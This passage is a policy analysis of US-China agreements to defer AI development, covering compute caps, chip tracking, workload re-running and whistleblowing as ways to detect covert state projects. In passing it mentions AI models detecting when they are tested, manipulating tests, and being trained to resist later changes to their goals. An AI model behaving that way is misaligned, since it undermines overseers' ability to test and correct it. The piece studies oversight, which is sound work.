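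## Which AI decisions might rivals defer, and what would secret defection be?

The INF Treaty dealt with missiles that both countries had already built, whereas most proposals for AI concern systems not yet built or choices not yet made. These proposals are deferral agreements, in which rivals promise to put off a decision or a line of development until stated conditions are met. The choice of what to put off determines what would count as secret cheating and how much of it an outsider could see.

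### Halting work towards superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They fear that it could wipe out humanity, and want to halt progress towards it until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement. People could keep using existing AI models.

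The draft limits training, the process in which a model learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

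To break the training limit unseen, a state would probably need a covert project, meaning forbidden AI work hidden from the other parties and inspectors. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations but four years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden data centre with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about 23 days. A run 100 times larger, about the scale of the biggest in 2025, would occupy some 23,000 H100s for 100 days. That many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

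The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, since better methods could bring progress without bigger training runs. Such research is much harder to observe. A company that still ran its existing models would keep engineers and chips to do so, and a few of the engineers could work on forbidden ideas. If asked, they would have a half-true explanation, as Biopreparat's staff did.

### Slowing the largest training runs

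A milder agreement would let AI development continue under a limit on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such an agreement and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its stated aim is a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and a low enough cap would amount to a halt. A higher cap, or one that rose on a schedule, would only slow development.

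Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes two ways to set a cap. Governments could limit how many operations a developer performs in a given period, for example 10²¹ a month, or how much hardware it may own. Outsiders could check the hardware more easily, because they can count chips but can't tell by looking at a chip what it is calculating.

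Cheating on a cap could resemble the whaling fraud. The owner of a known data centre might train a model there and record the work as ordinary service to customers, much as Soviet inspectors recorded a right whale as two humpbacks. The owner might also split one large training run into several that each appeared to be under the limit. These violations can be large or small, and a rival that suspected a small one might decide, as Norway did, that it was not worth a quarrel.

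A fixed cap on compute would also weaken over time even if nobody cheated. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the permitted compute would fit under the cap in a little over four years. The 2025 draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

### Keeping people in charge of military force

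In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed more broadly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

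In the same interview Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, which is a much stricter rule. It would cover a drone picking its own target in battle, which is a military decision but not the launch of a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent gave no end date or conditions for lifting it, so it is a deferral only in the loose sense that either government could later decide the machines had become reliable enough.

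Satellites can photograph a drone or a missile battery, but not the software that controls when it fires. A state could cheat by giving its weapons an autonomous mode and leaving it switched off until a war. As with the Soviet standby factories, an inspector would see nothing forbidden in peacetime.

A state could also have a person approve every strike the computer recommends, with a few seconds to look at each. Officers might believe that this complies with the agreement. Unless the parties agree on how much time and information a person needs to decide, they may not be able to say whether it is cheating.

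### Putting off choices that are hard to undo

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what future it wanted before making irreversible choices. Giving AI systems lasting authority over a government or an economy would be one such choice. Ord does not define a violation, because he is making a philosophical proposal rather than drafting a treaty.

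Laws and appointments are mostly public, so outsiders would notice if a state formally put an AI system in charge of something, but they might not notice if ministers signed whatever the system recommended. A government could also bind its successors by secretly training the systems it depended on to resist later changes to their goals. Both breaches could develop gradually, and the people involved might disagree about when they had broken the agreement.

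A deferral agreement already exists for space. In the Moon Agreement of 1979, the parties promised to set up an international regime for mining the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system when mining was "about to become feasible". Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not. All three have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids national claims to territory in space but leaves it open to dispute who owns what a company mines there.

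Of these promises, the one not to seize resources in space would probably be the hardest to break undetected, because other countries can track rocket launches. But a state could secretly design and build the machines it needed, then launch them before anyone could respond. The promise would therefore do little unless it also covered these preparations, which could pass for ordinary space research.

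### How much compute secret research needs

For a halt, the most important question is how far a covert project could get with a few chips. To estimate this, Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives five examples, with the hardware converted into H100s at 1,000 trillion operations a second each.

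| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training across the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50 |
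| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

According to Scher's summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations with less than the equivalent of 8 H100s. The 2025 draft would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher calls a cluster of 8 "effectively undetectable", since he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

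The finding has some weaknesses, most of which make secret research look easier than it is. Published papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. Barnett could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. He also looked only at the first paper on each idea, not at later work to confirm it on larger models. The hardware used to develop new ideas has roughly doubled in power each year, and if that trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them more efficiently.

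The more important objection is that a good result on a small model may not hold for a large one. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who said in 2025 that many ideas work in small experiments and then do worse than hoped at scale. He also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at small and large scales. A team with 8 hidden chips could therefore collect dozens of promising ideas without knowing which would work in a large model.

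To find out, the team would need a much larger hidden data centre, or would have to secretly run its experiments in one that inspectors were monitoring. Scher thinks a covert project would be tempted to use monitored data centres, because they would have most of the world's compute. A small cluster therefore seems enough for secret research, but probably not for secretly building a model that rivals the best ones. The research could still help the state later. If the agreement ended or the state openly left it, its scientists would start with years of ideas that nobody else had.

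### Fewer people to keep the secret

Insiders exposed both Soviet violations, and they could also expose a covert AI project run by human scientists. Scher puts the number of people worldwide who matter to frontier AI research at perhaps tens of thousands, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Few people have the skills to advance the field, so a state would have to recruit from a fairly small group whose members often know each other's work.

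This protection will weaken as AI systems take over the research. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans were still important to the research, but that AI might be doing much or all of it by the time an agreement took effect. Once AI does all of it, a covert project will no longer need human experts, only compute.

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of telling an outsider, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and one known to 50 has a 95 per cent chance. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently, which they do not. A state could also choose 50 people for their loyalty and pay them well, which would be harder to do with 1,000.

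A small team has one disadvantage for the cheat, because each member would know most of the plan and a single defector could reveal as much as Pasechnik did, or more. The project would still need people to build the data centre, supply its electricity and replace broken chips, though they might believe it was an ordinary commercial site. Most of the staff at Biopreparat's institutes had a cover story too, but many could have guessed the truth from their work. Automated research would remove most of the people whose work would let them guess.

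Scher points out that inspectors have an advantage with AI systems, because governments can monitor them far more closely than they could monitor people, with few of the usual legal and moral objections. But inspectors can do this only on machines they know about, and an AI system is easy to copy onto hidden ones.

### What a cheat could gain

Illegal whaling brought gains one whale at a time, and the extra catch did not threaten any other country's safety. The biological weapons did, but the Soviet Union never used them in war. A rival that discovered either violation ten years late could still respond, although it had lost whales or unknowingly run a risk.

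A hidden lead in AI might leave rivals less time to respond. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and that this might produce AI well beyond human ability in "months or a few years". The other parties would be standing still as promised, so even a slow covert project would pull ahead of them. A finished AI model can also be copied onto any suitable chips, without the factory that a new missile needs. Its owner could use it quietly, for example to break into foreign computer networks or to speed up weapons research.

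Speed also makes cheating harder to deter. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if one ignores the cost of trying, a state has no reason to cheat as long as

G ÷ S ≤ 1 + τ(1 − λ) ÷ λ

Suppose a rival has a 30 per cent chance each year of catching an unfinished project (τ). If the project has a 10 per cent chance of success each year (λ), cheating is worthwhile only if the prize (G) is more than 3.7 times the reward for compliance (S). If the yearly chance of success is 50 per cent, the prize only has to be more than 1.3 times the reward.

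A covert project may well be slower than this. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments, and a thousand of them sharing a few hidden chips would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and that studies of automated research have produced conflicting results on the question. A research lead can also take years to turn into real-world power. The Soviet military, for example, never found a way to deliver its biological weapons to most of the United States.

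Rivals might also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. A state that discovered a violation could restart its own work, probably with far more chips than the cheat had hidden, but this would help only if it found out in time.

Scher and colleagues would add that superintelligence wouldn't benefit whoever built it, because they would probably lose control of it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. The governments likely to cheat are those that doubt it or plan to stop development just short of the danger.

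A decisive lead within months therefore seems plausible mainly if AI can already do most AI research when the agreement begins and the cheat has hidden a large data centre. Otherwise the lead would probably take years to build. It took 14 years for the first defector to expose the Soviet weapons programme, so exposure at that pace would come too late even if the lead took five years.

Cheating could still be likely even if there were less to gain from it. Soviet whalers broke the rules to earn monthly bonuses, and Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted laboratories more than weapons. An AI research director might keep a forbidden project going to protect a budget, even if the project could never change the balance of power.

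### Where the US-China talks stand

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but they have not announced any agreement to limit training or research. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi urged safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

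The September meeting produced two modest results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, although the American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

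On 10 November Bessent said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help governments later defer dangerous AI, because they will need a shared way to tell which systems are dangerous.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

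The United States has meanwhile kept trying to slow China's AI development without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip China may buy is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while the country tried to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, any later agreement will be harder to check, because Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking new chips relies on a handful of companies making nearly all of them.

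## How far could secret AI work be detected?

Chips are easier to watch than anything else that goes into AI. Algorithms and training data take up little space, while a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose that owners declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

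- that each declared job took place as described
- that it obeyed the rules
- that the data centre did nothing large that its owner left out
- that nobody has a large data centre they have not declared

A state that cheats can evade whichever check is weakest, so perfect inspection of its declared machines would achieve little if it could hide others. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and smaller projects are harder to find.

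### Counting and tracing chips

A chip inventory needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The parties agree which chips count. The definition in US export controls would leave out most gaming and general-purpose processors.
2. Each state declares its AI data centres and registers every chip there, with its owner and location.
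3. Inspectors visit and check the identity numbers of a random sample.
4. Cameras and guarded exits show whether chips leave between visits.
5. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and keep track of them from then on.

Random checks can reveal large losses with little effort. If 1 per cent of the registered chips at a site are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the chance is 26 per cent.

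Sampling covers only registered chips, however, and the main uncertainty is about unregistered ones. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But companies had already sold millions before anyone proposed a register. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, after about half a million in 2023. If inspectors found 99 per cent of both years' chips, they would still miss 20,000 to 25,000. Together, these could reach the 2025 draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in a day or two. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but inspectors could not be sure of that.

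Governments could look for secret data centres instead. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres house AI chips, and satellite photographs are unlikely to show which ones do. Western analysts had the same trouble with suspected Soviet weapons sites. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. They expect tracing chips to be more reliable, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several smaller sites.

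Chips could also help reveal where they are. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the farthest it could be from each server. This works only if the chip is online and nobody can copy the secret key that identifies it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect the key well enough against a determined government.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

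A report can give the correct number of items but describe them falsely, as when Soviet fleets reported female sperm whales as males. Inspectors could likewise find every chip in place without knowing that the owner was using them to train a forbidden model. The United Nations brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), written by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

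The simplest check is to let inspectors read the code, but that exposes some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Power meters reveal much less. Training a model and running a finished one often draw power in different patterns, though an owner could disguise the difference at some cost. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once, record the power pattern of the approved job, and come back if the pattern changes.

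Another option is to limit communication between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while answering users' questions requires far fewer. Owners could divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with only slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the limits might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and could fail if developers find ways to train with less communication.

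#### Re-running a declared workload

Suppose a company declares that its chips spent three months training an approved model. During training, it saves regular snapshots of the model, together with the code, data and settings. It also gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string that doesn't reveal what is in the records but lets inspectors check later that nobody has changed them.

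The inspectors choose a few intervals between snapshots at random. A secure data centre that both sides trust loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the declared steps and compares the result with the later snapshot. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. Repeating only these samples takes a small fraction of the original computing power.

The inspectors then add up the chip time used by the jobs they have confirmed and subtract it from the time the site's chips were available. If too little time remains for a forbidden training run, they can argue that the site complied.

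There are several uncertainties in this procedure:

- **Honest results may not match exactly.** Chips round numbers, and the order of their calculations can vary. Inspectors have to distinguish such differences from fraud. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is achievable for running finished models, but harder for training.
- **Someone might invent a record that passes.** Inspectors can require a random order for the training data, or test whether each snapshot best remembers the data it saw last. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments.
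- **The sums may not add up even for an honest owner.** Chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work would then look unexplained.
- **The trusted data centre does not exist yet.** Both governments would have to believe that it could not leak their secrets or falsify results.

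Baker and colleagues expect measurements taken from outside the chips to have significant margins of error. These errors would matter more as an agreement ages, because better algorithms would reduce the compute a dangerous project needs.

Security features inside the chips could give a more exact record. But the United States and China would each have to trust chips the other might have designed, and researchers have repeatedly broken such features in commercial products. If existing chips proved unsafe, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

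### Auditors, interviews and intelligence

Research is harder to monitor than training because it can consist of a few people writing code. In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 measures for checking a ban on research that would make AI more capable. Eight concern covert projects, twelve companies and researchers known to be capable of such research, and five the use of declared chips, while three would stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher says five of the 28, including public warnings by national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

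Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as US regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher sees more promise in AI systems that read a company's code and flag forbidden research without showing the rest to a human. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Auditors could also test models for improvements that permitted work cannot explain. The biologist Graeme Chittleborough used similar reasoning to infer illegal whaling from the humpbacks' death rate. The method works less well for AI because researchers cannot predict well how much a model should improve, and some models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Auditors also cannot test a model that its owner keeps secret.

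The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, which is a precedent for using interviews to detect secret AI work. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detectors to support such interviews. Baker and colleagues advise against this because governments could abuse the technology. Existing polygraphs are unreliable, so for now interviewers would have to rely mainly on contradictions between people's accounts.

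Intelligence agencies can look for chip rentals and unusual hiring or construction, intercept communications, and recruit informants, all without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only large physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

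If intelligence pointed to a site, an international judge might issue a search warrant, but this power could go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that states have no right to refuse, yet no state has ever requested one.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Staff can report almost any kind of violation, including those at sites inspectors don't know about. Scher ranks whistleblowing and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find covert projects, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

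That programme deals mostly with companies, and the government running it wants the information. A state with a covert AI project would try to stop its staff from talking. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation would not give anyone away. Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their work, which might reveal a false declaration even if they knew nothing about the wider violation.

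Rewards could encourage false accusations, so inspectors would pay only after confirming a report independently. Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum could matter more than money to someone whose relatives live under the government they are accusing.

A large AI project involves enough people for such a programme to be useful. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If, as before, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a secret project in any year, a project with 287 people has a 92 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years. If protection and rewards made each person ten times more likely to report it, that chance would fall to 42 per cent. The benefit would shrink as AI took over the research.

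### What works now and what needs years

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, made in November 2024, of how long some of these methods would take to develop.

| Method | What it can reveal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Whether declared chips are in place | Under 1 year |
| Satellite photographs | Large buildings and power supplies | Under 1 year |
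| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Violations known to staff | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the groups can train a large model together | Under 1 year |
| Joint guarding of data centre exits | Whether chips leave | Under 2 years |
| Power patterns of approved jobs | Whether chips have changed what they are doing | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job took place as described | 1–5 years |
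| Signals that locate chips | A chip's rough location | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors on chips | Details of a chip's activity | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could enter buildings, count chips and read code instead of relying on advanced sensors. This assumes governments are willing to let them in.

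In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that governments will want to protect even their most sensitive uses of AI. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI weapons. The two reports therefore differ less about the technology than about how much states would agree to show each other.

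Harack and colleagues think devices placed outside the chips, for example on network cables, could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure monitor that sits beside a chip would take one to two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit. The shorter estimate is a best case and covers simpler devices. Both groups expect new security features inside the chips to take several years.

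Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement on its own. Methods that rely on people could offer some assurance soon, but a capable state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have improved and tested them.

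The six layers may not be fully independent. If only a few loyal people know about a project, whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to fail together, and informants will be hard to recruit. Harack and colleagues also warn against making an agreement depend on such methods alone.

Serious development had barely begun when these reports appeared. Baker and colleagues found that one promising family of hardware monitors received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, a tiny fraction of what the chips cost. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In his June catalogue, Scher had found that checks on chip use still needed significant research. So although two years have passed since the estimates in the table,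 the waiting times have probably not shortened by that much.

Researchers in the United States and China are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) discussed three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They found that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements need more testing and more talks with public authorities and industry. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more confident about the mathematics, and argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's data. But such a proof would not rule out other work on undeclared chips.

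### Which promises are easiest to check

The methods work best on activities that need many chips. The table ranks what rivals might put off, from easiest to hardest to check.

| What rivals put off | Best evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs in known data centres | Chip counts, code access, re-running | Possible now with intrusive access; good within years if development succeeds |
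| Large training runs in hidden data centres | Chip tracing, intelligence, staff and suppliers | Fair for big sites, but uncertain while many older chips are missing from the register |
| Forbidden research at known companies | Auditors, code review, staff | Fair if inspectors see all the work |
| Certain uses of finished models | Records from every chip running the model | Poor if copies have spread |
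| Military use without human control | Inspections, intelligence | Very limited |
| Small experiments on hidden chips | Whistleblowers, intelligence | Poor |
| Plans and intentions | Informants, intercepted messages | Very poor |

An article in War on the Rocks calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power sources are visible. Small experiments lack that visibility, and researchers developed about half of the important published innovations with the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s. Inspectors may still be able to stop a cheat from using the results on a large scale. Scher proposes that they review training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which could reveal research done elsewhere. This check would not work if the cheat also had a large hidden data centre.

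A plan to cheat may leave no trace on a chip. A government can comply fully with an agreement now while intending to break it next year, much as the Soviet standby factories could sit idle until the order came to start production. A few officials may know of the plan, but it can change, so even an accurate report of it can soon be out of date.

### Would these methods have caught the Soviet Union?

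Insiders exposed both Soviet deceptions, but only after years. Regular private interviews might have exposed the false whaling figures much sooner. Anyone who had worked on deck could have compared the declared catch with what they had seen, and several biologists were unhappy enough to keep the true records. Many of them would still have stayed silent out of fear for their families and well-paid jobs.

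The interviews would have worked less well at Biopreparat, where few staff officially knew the work was offensive. An employee who believed the cover story about defence could have read a false declaration and honestly confirmed it. Large training runs are more like the whaling, because many engineers can see what they are building. A small research project could be more like Biopreparat, especially if its staff believed their experiments were permitted.

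The whaling observers show that inspectors also need a reason to report what they find. Japan's observers had reasons to stay silent about Soviet violations, while the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory worked for a rival government that wanted to know about any violations. American and Chinese inspectors could resemble either group, depending on whether their governments still wanted the limits enforced. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office might hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. These interviewers might also be less willing to overlook violations that suited both rivals.

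The IWC's advisers set the strange Soviet figures aside, and some people dismissed the mismatched whale marks as copying errors, so better data alone would not have been enough to expose the cheating. A registered AI chip found in the wrong place could be dismissed in the same way. Re-running an AI workload can give different results even when no one has cheated, which would make real discrepancies easy to explain away.

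Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and then demanding closer access or a temporary halt to the use of the suspected chips. If the parties agreed in advance which discrepancies required an inquiry, they could ask questions without risking a diplomatic quarrel. The IWC had no such rule, so the Soviet Union never had to explain its reported catches.

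## Is an agreement worth making if cheating might go unseen?

No existing method could assure a government that its rival had no hidden AI project. A government that signed a deferral agreement would therefore accept some risk that the other side was cheating, and analysts disagree about whether it should.

### The case for refusing

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, predicts that China would sign an AI agreement and then ignore it, while US law would force American companies to comply. China also trails in AI models and the hardware to run them, so Dodge and Hochberg think it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They compare this with Soviet cheating on nuclear treaties and with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World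 War. The other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports Dodge and Hochberg's point about unequal obedience. In 1976 US departments certified that they were complying, while the Soviet Union was building up its secret programme. But Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes largely from trade, and a government that bends trade rules to help its exporters might still keep a promise it thought protected it from disaster. A state can also treat some agreements differently from others, as the Soviet government did when it let American inspectors live beside its missile factory at Votkinsk while hiding its biological weapons sites.

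Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the resulting advantage could last five to ten years. But this plan also depends on finding hidden chips. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise the destination of servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. If American officials could trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could use much the same methods to check an agreement.

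James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research organisation, thinks AI agreements are premature. He warns that China might negotiate mainly to hamper American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional weapons it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. China would have no need to cheat if it could get terms like these. Lewis would rather strengthen existing treaties such as the BWC, because nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting limits.

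### Keeping cheating small or making it costly

Supporters of a halt to superintelligence accept that some cheating would go unseen. They expect chip tracking and inspections to expose any project large enough to be dangerous, and the threat of sanctions, or even attacks on data centres, to deter the rest. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would sit on the governing council, but each would also get support for checking compliance independently. Neither would have to persuade the other before looking for evidence, whereas under the BWC a state had to persuade the Security Council first.

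This defence is fairly convincing for large training runs. It is weaker for research on a few hidden chips, and weaker still if AI can do that research without many people. It is also doubtful that a government would carry out a threat of force against a country with nuclear weapons. It might if it was sure that the alternative was extinction, but its evidence of a violation would probably be ambiguous.

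Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries need only agree on which catastrophes to avoid. She proposes that they settle in advance on warning signs and on which work would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing much more of its own research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or a sudden rise in a developer's use of chips. She accepts that nobody can verify this perfectly, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

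A clear trigger would leave less room for argument than a general promise to be careful. But most of the signs that could serve as triggers would appear first inside a country's own laboratories, and its government would have to report them, as the whaling countries had to report their own violations. Outsiders would have the best chance of detecting a sharp rise in chip use for themselves.

An American threat could help deter China from cheating on an AI agreement. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI development, and to give it up in exchange for an agreement that slows both countries. The same threat could help sustain the agreement, since China would know that a breach might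 lead to throttling. This would work only if the United States could detect the breach and could still slow China down.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest. She notes that a social media account linked to Chinese state television has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. The end of the Cold War gives her view some support, since Bush and Thatcher kept their complaints about Soviet biological weapons mostly private while they needed Gorbachev's help on other matters. Officials might likewise hesitate to report a violation of an AI agreement tied to trade, because an accusation would also put the trade at risk.

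### Was the BWC worth signing?

The best defence of the BWC is that the United States sacrificed very little for it. Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, and American generals were not forgoing a useful weapon in return for a Soviet promise. Late in 1971, Rogers told the president in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the convention "stems from your decision to renounce all biological weapons". He added that it was less important than the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and recommended a less grand setting for the signing ceremony.

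The treaty also turned one country's policy into a rule for every country that joined. *Biological Weapons Disarmament*, a paper in Meselson's archive at Harvard, says the American renunciation and the treaty "essentially ended apprehension" that armed forces might come to accept disease as a weapon, but it also says that nobody knew whether other countries had such weapons.

It is hard to measure how much the rule achieved, because few governments had wanted these weapons in the first place. But it did put the Soviet Union at some disadvantage. Because the Soviet government had to hide its weapons, it could not use them to deter anyone. Without the BWC, the Soviet programme would have been alarming but legal. Because the treaty existed, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep its promise after Pasechnik defected, and Yeltsin later had an agreement to bring Russia back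 into line with.

Critics can reply that the treaty helped a violator hide its cheating. The Soviet Union got credit for disarming while it was arming, and it could describe suspicious laboratories as defensive, which the treaty allowed. Other governments may also have prepared less carefully for an attack with weapons that nearly everyone had renounced. Dodge and Hochberg complain more generally that arms control treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while violators went on learning.

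That last complaint applies only partly to the BWC. The United States could still study germs to develop vaccines and protective equipment, and did so at Fort Detrick. If NATO was poorly prepared for biological attack, the treaty did not require this. The charge that the treaty gave the Soviet programme cover is more serious, but refusing to sign would probably not have stopped the programme. The United States would still have had no biological weapons, and Soviet scientists and officers would still have wanted their laboratories.

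The treaty was therefore probably worth signing, even though one of its founders cheated. A halt to AI would be much riskier, because the companies and governments leading the field would give up something they badly want.

### A break-even example

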